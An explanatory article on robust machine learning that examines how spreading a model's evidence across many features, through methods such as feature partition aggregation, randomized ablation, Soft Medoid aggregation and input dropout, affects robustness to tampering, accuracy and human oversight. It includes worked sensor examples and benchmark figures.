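# Training models to spread evidence across many features: robustness, oversight and cost

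## What does it mean to spread a model's evidence, and why might that help oversight?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or chatbot requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. In machine learning, a training algorithm produces the sorting rule, instead of a person writing it by hand. The algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The resulting program, called a model, is then used on new inputs.

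Many different rules can match the same examples. One might rely on a single strong cue, such as a telltale word in an email, while another might rely on dozens of weaker cues that mostly agree. The two can give the same answers on ordinary data and differ only when the strong cue is altered or removed. Researchers in robust statistics, computer security, interpretability (the study of how models compute their answers) and language-model safety have, mostly separately, built training methods that push models towards the second kind of rule. There is fairly direct evidence on whether these methods make models more robust. The evidence on whether they make models easier for people to oversee is thinner, and some of it suggests they make oversight harder.

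### Features, contributions and scores

A feature is a piece of information that a model uses. Input features are parts of what the model receives, such as a pixel, a word or a sensor reading. Internal features are signals that the model computes from its input, such as a code model's count of open brackets.

The simplest way to turn features into a decision is a linear score. Each feature $i$ has a value $x_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the model computes

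$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where $b$ is a constant that shifts the threshold. A positive score means one decision and a negative score the other. The product $w_ix_i$ is the feature's contribution: how much it pushes the score towards or away from the decision. A large neural network has no single weight per feature, so researchers have to estimate contributions there (they call such an estimate an attribution), but the idea carries over.

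Evidence is concentrated when a few features decide the outcome. It is spread when many contribute and no few of them can overturn it. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, put a number on this for linear spam and malware filters. Their evenness score is

$$E = \frac{|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|}{d \cdot \max_i |w_i|}$$

It equals 1 when all weights are the same size and falls to $1/d$ when only one weight is not zero.

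Spreading evidence requires redundancy, meaning that several features each carry enough information to support the same decision. Spreading also requires some form of regularization, which is a change to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A penalty on large weights is the classic example.

### Why ordinary training concentrates evidence

The best-known problem with concentrated evidence is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate.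 They also trained a small network on images where stars were always top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy dropped to random guessing when they moved the shapes. The position rule fit all the training data, and a test set from the same source could not have exposed it.

Training can stop at one cue when others are available, partly because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, changes the weights less as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. In a two-way decision, the loss on each example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score in favour of the correct label. The example's gradient on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$, but only 0.01, fifty times smaller, once a single feature has raised the margin to 4.6. Other features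 may predict the label just as well, but the gradient is by then too small to increase their weights much.

This effect is called gradient starvation, a term older than the paper *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which analyses it and demonstrates it on a small example. The researchers trained a network on points with two informative coordinates, then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone was just enough. The network stopped using the vertical one, and neither longer training nor several standard regularizers restored its use. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2005) described something similar in language processing in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, where a few highly indicative features swamp many weaker ones and leave their weights undertrained.

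A network can rely almost entirely on one feature even when another predicts the label equally well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on paired images in which a handwritten zero always appeared with a car and a handwritten one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. After training, shuffling the digits among the images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it. The networks also stayed confident when the two halves contradicted each other. In a synthetic dataset, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones, so ease of learning, as well as accuracy, affects which features they use.

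Those datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds widely, but more realistic tests show the same kind of damage. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background usually matches the type of bird, a standard classifier reached 88.8% accuracy on ordinary test data but 32.2% on its worst combination of bird and background (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*). *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that, in language models, the loss on a passage drops as soon as the model picks up one easy pattern, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has learned nothing deeper.

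However, relying on more features is not always safer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a fixed penalty for a rule's complexity and a penalty for its errors that grows with the dataset. With little data, the best rule is a simple shortcut. With more data, a more robust rule makes few enough errors to justify its complexity. With still more, the best rule uses every predictive cue, including cues that work only in the settings the training data came from. Relying on ten shortcuts is no more robust than relying on one if a change of setting breaks all ten.

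### Ten sensors

In a small example of the trade-off, an alarm system has to decide whether a machine is faulty. The machine is faulty half the time. One sensor is right 99% of the time, and nine others are each right 60% of the time. Every sensor reports +1 (faulty) or −1 (fine), and their errors are independent given the machine's true state.

When sensors are independent, accuracy is highest if each one is weighted by its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that it is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. By Bayes' rule, each reading multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, and multiplying these factors across sensors means adding their logarithms. The strong sensor's weight is $\ln 99 = 4.60$, and each weak sensor's is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. All nine weak sensors together reach about 3.65, so they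 can't outvote the strong one even when they are unanimous.

So the most accurate system follows only the strong sensor. It is right 99% of the time, but always wrong if an attacker can force that sensor to give the wrong reading.

With the weights at 3 to 1, let $k$ be the number of weak sensors that are right. If the strong sensor is right, the score in favour of the truth is $3 + k - (9-k) = 2k - 6$. The system is right when $k \ge 4$ (probability 90.1%) and ties when $k = 3$ (7.4%). A coin toss settles ties, so its accuracy in this case is 93.8%. If the strong sensor is wrong, the score is $2k - 12$, so the system needs seven or more weak sensors to be right (23.2%), or six and a won coin toss (half of 25.1%), for an accuracy of 35.7%. Without an attacker the strong sensor is right 99% of the time, so the overall accuracy is $0.99 \times 93.8 + 0.01 \times 35.7 = 93.2\%$. The same steps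 give the figures for equal weights.

| Weights, strong : weak | Evenness | Accuracy, no tampering | Accuracy, strong sensor forced wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 : 0.41 (log-odds) | 0.18 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 3 : 1 | 0.40 | 93.2% | 35.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 1.00 | 81.5% | 60.8% |

Equal weights reduce accuracy sharply, raising the error rate from one in a hundred to nearly one in five. The 3-to-1 system beats the log-odds system only if tampering hits the strong sensor in more than about 14% of cases. Its weighting would be the most accurate if the strong sensor were right only 77% of the time. Spreading evidence therefore means deliberately trusting a feature less than its performance in the training data would justify. This makes sense if the training data overstate the feature's reliability, but otherwise it reduces accuracy needlessly.

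The results also depend on how the strong sensor fails. If it merely goes dead and contributes nothing, all three systems follow the majority of the nine weak sensors and are right 73.3% of the time. A system that had never learned any weights for the weak sensors, like the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment, would do no better than chance. The example also optimistically assumes that errors are independent, when one power cut could take out all nine weak sensors together. And ten sensors offer very little redundancy compared with an image or a page of text, so these percentages don't show how much accuracy real models would lose by spreading their evidence.

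### Ways to train for spread evidence

Nobody can set the weights of a large network by hand as in the table, so the methods work through training.

Input dropout deletes randomly chosen input features during training, which penalises any rule that relies heavily on one of them. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) proposed a harsher method that deletes the most helpful features for each example.

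Weight limits penalise a model's largest weight, so that an attacker has to change more features to flip a decision. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) makes this argument for a detector of malicious Android apps.

Voting methods train separate models on separate groups of features and combine their answers. Sutton and colleagues called their version feature bagging. Separating the features matters because Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles of networks still relied on the simplest feature.

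The newest family of methods trains language models so that a safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, depends on several internal signals instead of one.

### Three tasks of oversight

Oversight is a vaguer goal than accuracy under attack. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when they see a risk. They add that to intervene, people must understand when action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. Similarly, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

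For judging training methods it helps to split this into three tasks:

- **Predicting behaviour:** knowing in advance what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried yet.
- **Checking reasons:** finding out what drove a particular decision, and whether it was a legitimate basis.
- **Correcting the model:** changing what it does, from overruling one output to retraining, without breaking the rest.

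A method can help with one of these and hurt another.

### The case for spreading, and the rival case

Spreading a model's evidence across many features should make its behaviour easier to predict, because if no single cue can flip a decision, an odd word or a dead pixel should not flip it either. This matters most when the overseer doesn't know which cue the model uses. Someone who knows that the log-odds alarm copies one sensor can predict it perfectly. The pneumonia detector was also simple, but it surprised people because they had not thought of the hospital token. A model that draws on several features can also become less confident when they disagree, which gives a human monitor a reason to take a second look.

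One argument against spreading evidence is that a decision based on few reasons is easier to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defends sparse models, which use few features, by arguing that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. A model that weights ten sensors equally already exceeds that limit. Sparse models are also easier to troubleshoot, and they make it easier to work out how changing one input would change a prediction.

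Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the internals of language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code with most connections forced to zero, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many internal features. The part of the network that handled a given simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in a normal model of similar quality. One such part decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using a single internal signal that averaged open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Predicting an unfamiliar failure from a model's internal workings is about as good as oversight gets, but they did this only on toy tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes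 keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

The bracket example doesn't settle the matter for either side. The model depended on one signal, which made it easy to understand but also easy to fool. However, the same trick fooled normal models of similar ability, so their dense connections had not protected them. A model can be hard to understand without spreading its evidence. Demontis and colleagues faced the conflict more directly, because they wanted even weights for security and sparse weights for efficiency and readability. They designed a penalty that can be adjusted to favor one or the other.

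Spreading evidence can make a model easier or harder to correct. If an overseer discovers that one cue is a shortcut, a model that also uses other cues can keep working without it. But redundancy also protects unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour depends on ten cues, an engineer may have to find most of them before removing it.

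## How many features can be corrupted before the decision changes?

In the alarm example, an attacker who controls the strong sensor always defeats the log-odds weights but usually fails against equal weights. Statisticians began measuring this kind of difference around 1970, in averages of measurements rather than classifiers.

### The breakdown point

An estimator is a rule that turns a set of measurements into a single number, such as their mean. Hampel defined an estimator's breakdown point in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971), and in *Robust Estimation* (1973) explained it as the fraction of gross errors needed to make the estimator completely unreliable. Gross errors are mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point or a miscopied number. Hampel thought that 5 to 10% of the values in an ordinary dataset were wrong.

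Hampel's definition concerns very large samples. Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983) introduced a simpler version for a sample of fixed size, which Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, restate. Take an estimator $T$ and a sample $x$ of $n$ values. Its breakdown point is

$$\varepsilon^*(T,x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{x'} |T(x)-T(x')| = \infty\Big\}$$

where $x'$ ranges over all the samples that someone could make by replacing at most $k$ of the values. In words, it is the smallest fraction of the values that an adversary has to replace to push the estimate as far away as they like.

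Corrupting one value can move the mean by any amount, because replacing $x_1$ with a number $M$ moves the mean by $(M-x_1)/n$, and $M$ can be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is therefore $1/n$, which approaches zero as the sample grows.

The adversary must replace about half the values to move the median arbitrarily far. If it replaces fewer than half, the untouched values are a majority, so the median stays between the smallest and largest of them, however extreme the replacements are. The median's breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 5/9 for nine values and 5/10 for ten.

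Hampel illustrated the difference with a famous dataset on two sleeping drugs. The ten differences in extra sleep were 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0 hours. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. Dropping the suspicious 4.6 lowers the mean to 1.24. Mistyping 4.6 as 46 would raise the mean to 5.72 but leave the median at 1.30.

However, an estimate can stay finite and still be badly wrong. Replacing the four smallest of the ten sleep values with enormous numbers raises the median from 1.3 to 3.5. Four replacements are below the breakdown point and can't push the median any higher. But 3.5 is still a poor summary of the original data.

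The median also wastes information when the data are clean, just as equal weights make the alarm less accurate. For large samples from a normal distribution, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's. But a little contamination can reverse the ranking. Hampel recounts a 1960 calculation in which the statistician John Tukey mixed normal data with a small share of values that had three times the spread. When that share reached 10%, the mean was already less precise than the median, although none of the values was wildly wrong.

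The trimmed mean falls in between. It discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest, and its breakdown point equals that fraction. Peter Huber, who had helped to popularise the breakdown point, later wrote in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near the maximum of 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

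### From measurements to features

If a training set is a table with one row per example and one column per feature, the classical breakdown point is the smallest fraction of rows that must be corrupted to make a method fail. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, applied it to neural networks, treating a network as broken when corrupted training data can drive its weights to infinity. Under standard training for predicting a number, one corrupted target value is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/n$. Clipping the size of each update doesn't help, because the corrupted example keeps pushing the weights in the same direction at every step. Averaging only the $h$ smallest of the $n$ gradients raises the breakdown point for corrupted targets to $(n-h+1)/n$.

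A model that is already in use has fixed weights, and the threat is that someone alters the features of its input. The count is therefore of altered columns in a single row. Failure also can't be defined as the output going to infinity, because a classifier can only output one of a few labels. Under the original definition it would never break down, just as a mean clamped between −1,000 and 1,000 never would. The useful number is how many features an attacker has to alter to flip the decision. This adaptation is in the spirit of the original. Looking back in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel wrote that different needs require different definitions, and that the breakdown point should be a flexible tool.

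To change the alarm's decision by reversing the fewest sensors, an attacker should start with the supporting sensors that have the largest weights, because reversing a supporting sensor lowers the score by twice its weight. Suppose all ten sensors report a fault.

- With log-odds weights the score is 8.25. Reversing the strong sensor takes off 9.20, so **one** sensor is enough.
- With weights of 3 to 1 the score is 12. Reversing the strong sensor leaves 6, three weak sensors bring that to a tie, and a fourth flips it. The attacker needs **five** sensors.
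- With equal weights the score is 10, and each reversal takes off 2. Five produce a tie, and the attacker needs **six**.

The evenness score $E$ that Demontis and colleagues proposed gives a lower bound on this count. When all $d$ sensors agree, the decision score equals the sum of the weights' sizes, which is $E \cdot d \cdot \max_i|w_i|$. Each reversal lowers it by at most $2\max_i|w_i|$, so flipping the decision takes more than $Ed/2$ reversals. With equal weights this gives more than 5, which is exactly right. With weights of 3 to 1 it gives only more than 2, while the true figure is 5, because the bound uses the largest weight for every sensor.

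These are best cases, in which all ten sensors agree. That happens only about 1% of the time, since each weak sensor is right only 60% of the time. In the two most common patterns, the strong sensor is right and five or six of the weak ones agree with it. Changing the decision then takes two or three altered sensors in the equally weighted system and one or two in the 3-to-1 system. Robustness to altered features therefore depends on the input as well as the model. A model can give two inputs the same answer even though changing that answer takes many more altered features for one than for the other.

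The sensors can also report only +1 or −1, unlike many real features. If a sensor could report any number, an attacker could flip a linear score through any single sensor with a nonzero weight by making its reading extreme enough. Equal weights would not prevent this, just as an ordinary mean is not protected against one enormous value. To withstand large changes to a few features, a model must limit how much each feature can contribute, whatever its value.

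### Feature partition aggregation

Voting provides such a limit, because each voter has only one vote, however extreme its evidence. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses this idea in a training method called feature partition aggregation. The method divides the features into separate groups and trains one small model, or submodel, on each group. At test time every submodel votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

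This structure makes it possible to prove how many altered features a prediction can withstand, a number they call its certified feature robustness. Suppose label A has $a$ votes and the runner-up, B, has $b$, and suppose that A would win a tie. Each feature belongs to one group, so altering it can change at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead by 2. After $r$ altered features the lead is therefore at least $a-b-2r$, and A still wins as long as this is not negative. The largest whole number that satisfies the condition is

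$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{a-b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

or half the vote gap, rounded down. All the other labels start further behind than B, so they need at least as many changes to catch up. If B would win a tie, one has to subtract 1 from the gap before halving it.

Suppose 25 submodels classify a photo, with 18 voting for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for other labels. The gap is 13, so the guarantee is 6. If six votes changed from "cat" to "dog", "cat" would still win 12 to 11, but a seventh change would make "dog" win 12 to 11.

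Seven altered features would flip the label only if they fell in seven different groups and each one switched its submodel's vote to "dog". If several fell in the same group, they would change only one vote. Some submodels might also vote the same way despite an altered feature. The guarantee is therefore a minimum, and a real attacker may need to alter many more features.

The proof also covers tampering with the training data, because each submodel learns only from its own columns of the table. An attacker who corrupts one feature in every training example therefore affects only one submodel. Hammoudeh and Lowd considered a network of sensors belonging to different parties, where one compromised sensor would corrupt its column in every row. Defences that count bad rows don't work there, since every row is bad. The main version of the guarantee assumes that the training labels are correct.

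In a vote between two options, if the votes are written as zeros and ones, the majority choice is their median. When the task is to predict a quantity, the ensemble outputs the median of the submodels' predictions, and the guarantee is the number of features that an attacker can alter without pushing this median outside a chosen margin of error.

Like the median, voting can't tolerate corruption of more than half its inputs, even when the vote is unanimous. Those inputs are submodels, and an attacker needs to change only one feature to corrupt each one. An ensemble of 115 submodels on a 1,024-pixel image can therefore never guarantee its decision against changes to more than 57 pixels, under 6% of the image. Using more submodels raises this limit but gives each one less information.

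### Dividing up the features

The guarantee holds however the features are divided into groups, but its size depends heavily on how well each submodel predicts from its own group. A wrong vote cancels a right one, so useful information should be shared evenly among the submodels. Neighbouring pixels in an image carry nearly the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned pixels to submodels at regular intervals, giving each submodel a sparse sample of the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten categories, this raised the share of predictions with a given guarantee by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division. For tables of unordered features, it made no consistent difference.

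Any way of dividing the features into separate groups loses some information. For example, if a high temperature means a fault only when a machine is running slowly, no submodel can learn that rule when temperature and speed are in different groups. Overlapping groups could keep such pairs together, but then one altered feature can change several votes, and computing the exact guarantee becomes intractable in general. In the reported tests, overlapping groups did slightly better than random separate ones and often worse than regularly spaced ones.

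When there are more than two labels, votes for minor candidates are also wasted. Suppose 11 of the 25 submodels vote for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 8 for assorted other animals. The gap is 5, so the guarantee covers only two changed votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted a run-off election in which the top two labels go to a second round and every submodel backs whichever of the two it scores higher. If seven of the eight stray submodels prefer "cat", the second round is 18 to 7, and an attacker needs six changed votes to reverse it instead of three. The attacker could also try to eliminate "cat" in the first round or get a stronger opponent into the second, so the final guarantee is based on whichever attack needs the fewest changed votes. The run-off raised the typical guarantee on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13, but it makes no difference when there are only two labels.

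### Randomized ablation, and how the two compare

The main competing method at the time was randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced and Jia and colleagues improved. It uses one model instead of many. The method keeps a small random selection of the input's features, masks the rest and runs the model to get a label. It repeats this with up to 100,000 random selections and outputs the most common label. Training also uses masked inputs, because the model would otherwise fail on them.

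The reason this works is that a few altered features are missing from most of the masked copies. For CIFAR-10, each copy kept 15 of the 1,024 pixels. If an attacker alters 10 pixels, the chance that a random selection avoids all of them is

$$\binom{1014}{15}\Big/\binom{1024}{15} \approx 0.862$$

so only 13.8% of the copies contain an altered pixel. The other copies are exactly what they would have been without the attack, and so are the model's answers to them. At worst the attacker moves 13.8% of the votes from the leading label to its rival, which reduces the lead by 27.6 percentage points. Any label that leads by more than this is safe. Jia and colleagues found a tighter analysis that raised the typical guarantee on CIFAR-10 from 7 pixels to 10.

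Randomized ablation has too many possible selections to try them all, so it estimates the vote shares from a sample. Its guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, whereas the guarantee from feature partition aggregation is certain. It also covers only changes to the test input, not tampering with the training data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two methods on two image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. Models predict a temperature for Weather and a house price for Ames, and a prediction counts as correct if the temperature is within 3 °C of the true value or the price is within 15%. The guarantees below are medians over all test inputs, with wrong predictions ranked lowest. A median of 13 pixels means that the ensemble classifies at least half the test images correctly and would provably still do so no matter which 13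 pixels were changed in each.

| Dataset (number of features) | Partition: median guarantee, accuracy | Ablation: median guarantee, accuracy | Partition's accuracy when set to match ablation's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,024) | 13, 62.4% | 10, 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST (784) | 12, 87.2% | 10, 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather (128) | 4, 76.1% | 1, 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames (352) | 3, 65.5% | 1, 67.2% | 84.6% |

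The last column gives the fairest comparison because it holds the guarantee equal, and there the partition method is more accurate on all four datasets. But both methods are much less accurate than normal networks. Normal networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and guaranteeing the decision against 13 corrupted pixels out of 1,024 lowers that by about thirty percentage points. This drop is not surprising, since the setting with the best guarantee used 115 submodels, each of which classified a photo from about nine pixels.

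The gap on Weather comes from the share of votes that one altered feature can affect. In both methods, this equals the share of features used for each vote. Randomized ablation kept 45 of the 128 features in each copy, so one altered feature appeared in 35% of the copies. The partition method used 21 submodels with about six features each, so one altered feature could affect less than 5% of the votes. A submodel that always gets the same six features can specialise in them, which is probably why it needs fewer features than a single model that has to handle any random selection. The comparison was slightly uneven because the partition method used decision trees, which suit tables well but don't work with random masking, while ablation had to use linear models. But the partition method still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models.

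Randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 prediction, while the partition method, which runs each submodel only once, took about 7 milliseconds. On the Weather dataset, the partition method was about 3,100 times faster. But on the image datasets, at the settings with the best guarantees, training the partition method on a single machine took about ten times as long as training for ablation, though one could train the submodels in parallel.

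Defences designed for a specific attack can certify more predictions against it. A common example is a patch attack, in which something like a sticker covers a connected block of pixels. With 180 submodels, feature partition aggregation certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 predictions against changes to any 24 pixels, anywhere in the image. BagCert, a specialised patch defence, certified between 43.1% and 60.2% against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on their proportions. Another patch defence, based on masking, certified between 0% and 72.7%. The guarantees of both patch defences weaken or fail if the attacker uses several patches or an irregular shape. It makes sense to use a specialised defence if the form of the tampering is known in advance, and feature partition aggregation otherwise.

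### Medians inside graph neural networks

The methods so far combine whole predictions at the end. A median-like step can also go inside the model, at every point where it combines several signals into one. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) does this for graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected by links. In a citation network, the items are papers, and the task might be to predict each paper's subject. A graph neural network represents each paper as a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list by adding up or averaging the lists of linked papers.

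An attacker can exploit this by adding fake links, each of which puts another item into the average. Averaging does nothing to limit the effect of outliers. In one example that Geisler and colleagues plotted, outliers made up about a quarter of the neighbours and moved the average completely outside the region that the genuine neighbours occupied.

The ordinary median doesn't carry over neatly to lists of numbers, so they started from the medoid, which is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing a single point causes trouble in training, because the choice jumps suddenly from one point to another and the unchosen points get no gradient. It also throws away what the other neighbours have to offer. They therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average, the Soft Medoid, in which point $x_i$ has a weight proportional to

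$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j}\|x_j-x_i\|\Big)$$

Points near the centre of the set get large weights, and distant ones get weights close to zero. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. When $\tau$ is near zero, the formula selects the medoid, and as $\tau$ becomes very large, it approaches the ordinary mean.

Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is one half at any finite temperature. The reason is easiest to follow in a simplified case where $c$ genuine neighbours all sit at zero and $m$ fake ones sit together at distance $p$. A fake neighbour's distances add up to $cp$, and a genuine neighbour's to $mp$. The ratio of their weights is therefore

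$$\frac{\text{weight of a fake neighbour}}{\text{weight of a genuine neighbour}} = e^{-(c-m)p/\tau}$$

If the genuine neighbours are in the majority, the weight on the fakes shrinks exponentially as the attacker moves them further away, while their distance grows only in proportion to $p$. Their pull on the Soft Medoid therefore disappears when they are far enough away. With seven genuine neighbours, three fakes and a temperature of 1, placing the fakes at distance 1 moves the mean by 0.3 and the Soft Medoid by about 0.008. At distance 5, the mean moves by 1.5 and the Soft Medoid hardly at all. The attacker does best by keeping the fakes fairly close, but the damage they can do there is small.

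This proof covers only the averaging step inside a layer, not the final decision. To test the decision, the researchers used a method related to randomized ablation. It classifies many copies of the graph, each with randomly flipped links, and takes a vote. They then calculated how many added links each correct prediction could provably withstand. On Cora ML, a network of machine-learning papers, the average rose from 0.25 links for a standard graph network to 0.89 for their most robust version, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.0%. On Citeseer, a second citation network, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.89, and accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.2%.

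A breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, guaranteed robustness to less than one fake link on average, because most items in such networks have only a few neighbours. An attacker can outnumber two genuine neighbours with three fake ones. A robust average needs redundant links to work with, so the researchers' best version first connected each item to its neighbours' neighbours as well. This did little alone, but combined with the Soft Medoid it made items with few links up to eight times more robust. Training was also much slower, taking 211 milliseconds per pass through the Cora ML data, compared with 7 for a standard network with the same extra links.

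The hard medoid reached only 72.4% accuracy on Cora ML and withstood an average of 0.73 added links, while a Soft Medoid at a moderate temperature reached 79.5% and withstood 0.79 added links. Discarding every neighbour but one is evidently too drastic, which is consistent with Huber's warning about extreme breakdown points.

The same group's follow-up, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), replaced the Soft Medoid with a Soft Median that is about as robust but uses much less memory. This let the group defend graphs more than 100 times larger than those in earlier studies.

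### What the count leaves out

A guarantee of this kind applies only to the type of change being counted. For example, the standard Soft Medoid made the networks more robust to fake links but less robust to changes in the items' own attributes. Similarly, the proof for feature partition aggregation does not hold if an attacker changes every pixel slightly, because every submodel then has an altered feature.

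The count also depends on what one treats as a single feature. If each sensor in a network has a different owner, it makes sense to ask how many an attacker could compromise. But a spammer writes the whole email and can change seven words as easily as one. A guarantee that the decision survives six corrupted features also doesn't help if many features fail together.

More importantly for oversight, the guarantee does not depend on whether the features are good reasons for the decision. Geirhos and colleagues' pneumonia detector recognised hospitals partly by a metal token. Dividing the pixels among 25 submodels would protect it against someone who covers the token. But scanners in different hospitals may differ in brightness or contrast, which affects every part of the image. All 25 submodels could then learn to recognise the hospital from their own pixels and vote unanimously for "pneumonia"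 on a healthy patient's scan. This wrong prediction would be guaranteed to stay the same if any 12 pixels were corrupted, the highest guarantee that 25 submodels can give.

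## How does deleting inputs during training spread the evidence?

Input dropout trains a single model on inputs with randomly deleted features. It takes only a line or two to add to an existing training program. Feature partition aggregation always spreads the evidence, because each submodel uses a separate set of features, but whether input dropout does so depends on the training loss and on how the features are related. Input dropout also gives no guarantee for individual predictions.

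### The algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout for neural networks in 2012. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, study the version that deletes only inputs, which works with any learning algorithm. If $p$ is the probability of deleting a feature, training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training example.
2. For each of its features, toss a biased coin. With probability $p$, set the feature to zero. Otherwise divide it by $1-p$.
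3. Compute the model's loss on the altered example.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss, as in ordinary training.
5. Toss new coins for the next example, and again whenever the same example comes back.

After training, the model receives every feature unaltered. Dividing the surviving features by $1-p$ during training keeps each feature's average value the same. With $p = 0.5$, for example, a feature is zero half the time and doubled the other half.

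Deleting inputs counteracts gradient starvation. When dropout deletes a strong feature that had made the model confident, the margin falls back towards zero, so the gradient becomes large again and the weights of the remaining features can grow. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) also suggest in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* that dropout prevents the undertrained weights that Sutton and colleagues described, because each feature needs a useful weight in case others are deleted.

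### Why identical features share the weight

The effect is easiest to calculate for linear regression, where the model predicts a number $\sum_i w_ix_i$ and the loss is the squared difference from the true value $y$. Let $\tilde x_i$ be feature $i$ after the coin toss. Its mean is $x_i$. The mean of its square is $(1-p)\cdot x_i^2/(1-p)^2 = x_i^2/(1-p)$, so its variance is

$$\frac{x_i^2}{1-p} - x_i^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x_i^2$$

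The coin tosses are independent, so the variance of the whole prediction is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by $w_i^2$. The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\textstyle\sum_i w_i\tilde x_i\big)^2\Big] = \big(y-\textstyle\sum_i w_ix_i\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

On average, then, dropout training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for each feature, proportional to its squared weight times its squared value. The penalty's scaling factor, $p/(1-p)$, is 1 when dropout deletes half the features and 9 when it deletes 90% of them.

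Suppose $k$ features are identical copies with the value $x$. The prediction depends only on their total weight $W$, so the first term is the same however $W$ is divided among the copies. The penalty is proportional to $x^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which is $x^2W^2$ if one copy has all the weight. The sum of squares is smallest when every copy has weight $W/k$, which divides the penalty by $k$, since $k\cdot x^2(W/k)^2 = x^2W^2/k$.

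For example, let the true value and every copy equal 1, and let $p = 0.5$. A model with a weight of 1 on a single copy predicts either 0 or 2, so its squared error is always 1. A model with a weight of 0.1 on each of ten copies has an expected squared error of 0.1, because the errors from deleted and kept copies mostly cancel out.

An ordinary squared-weight penalty, which leaves out the factor $x_i^2$, also makes identical features share the weight equally, but it depends on the units in which each feature is measured. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the feature a thousand times larger and the weight it needs a thousand times smaller, so the ordinary penalty on that weight becomes a million times smaller. The dropout penalty stays the same because it depends on the contribution $w_ix_i$, which doesn't change.

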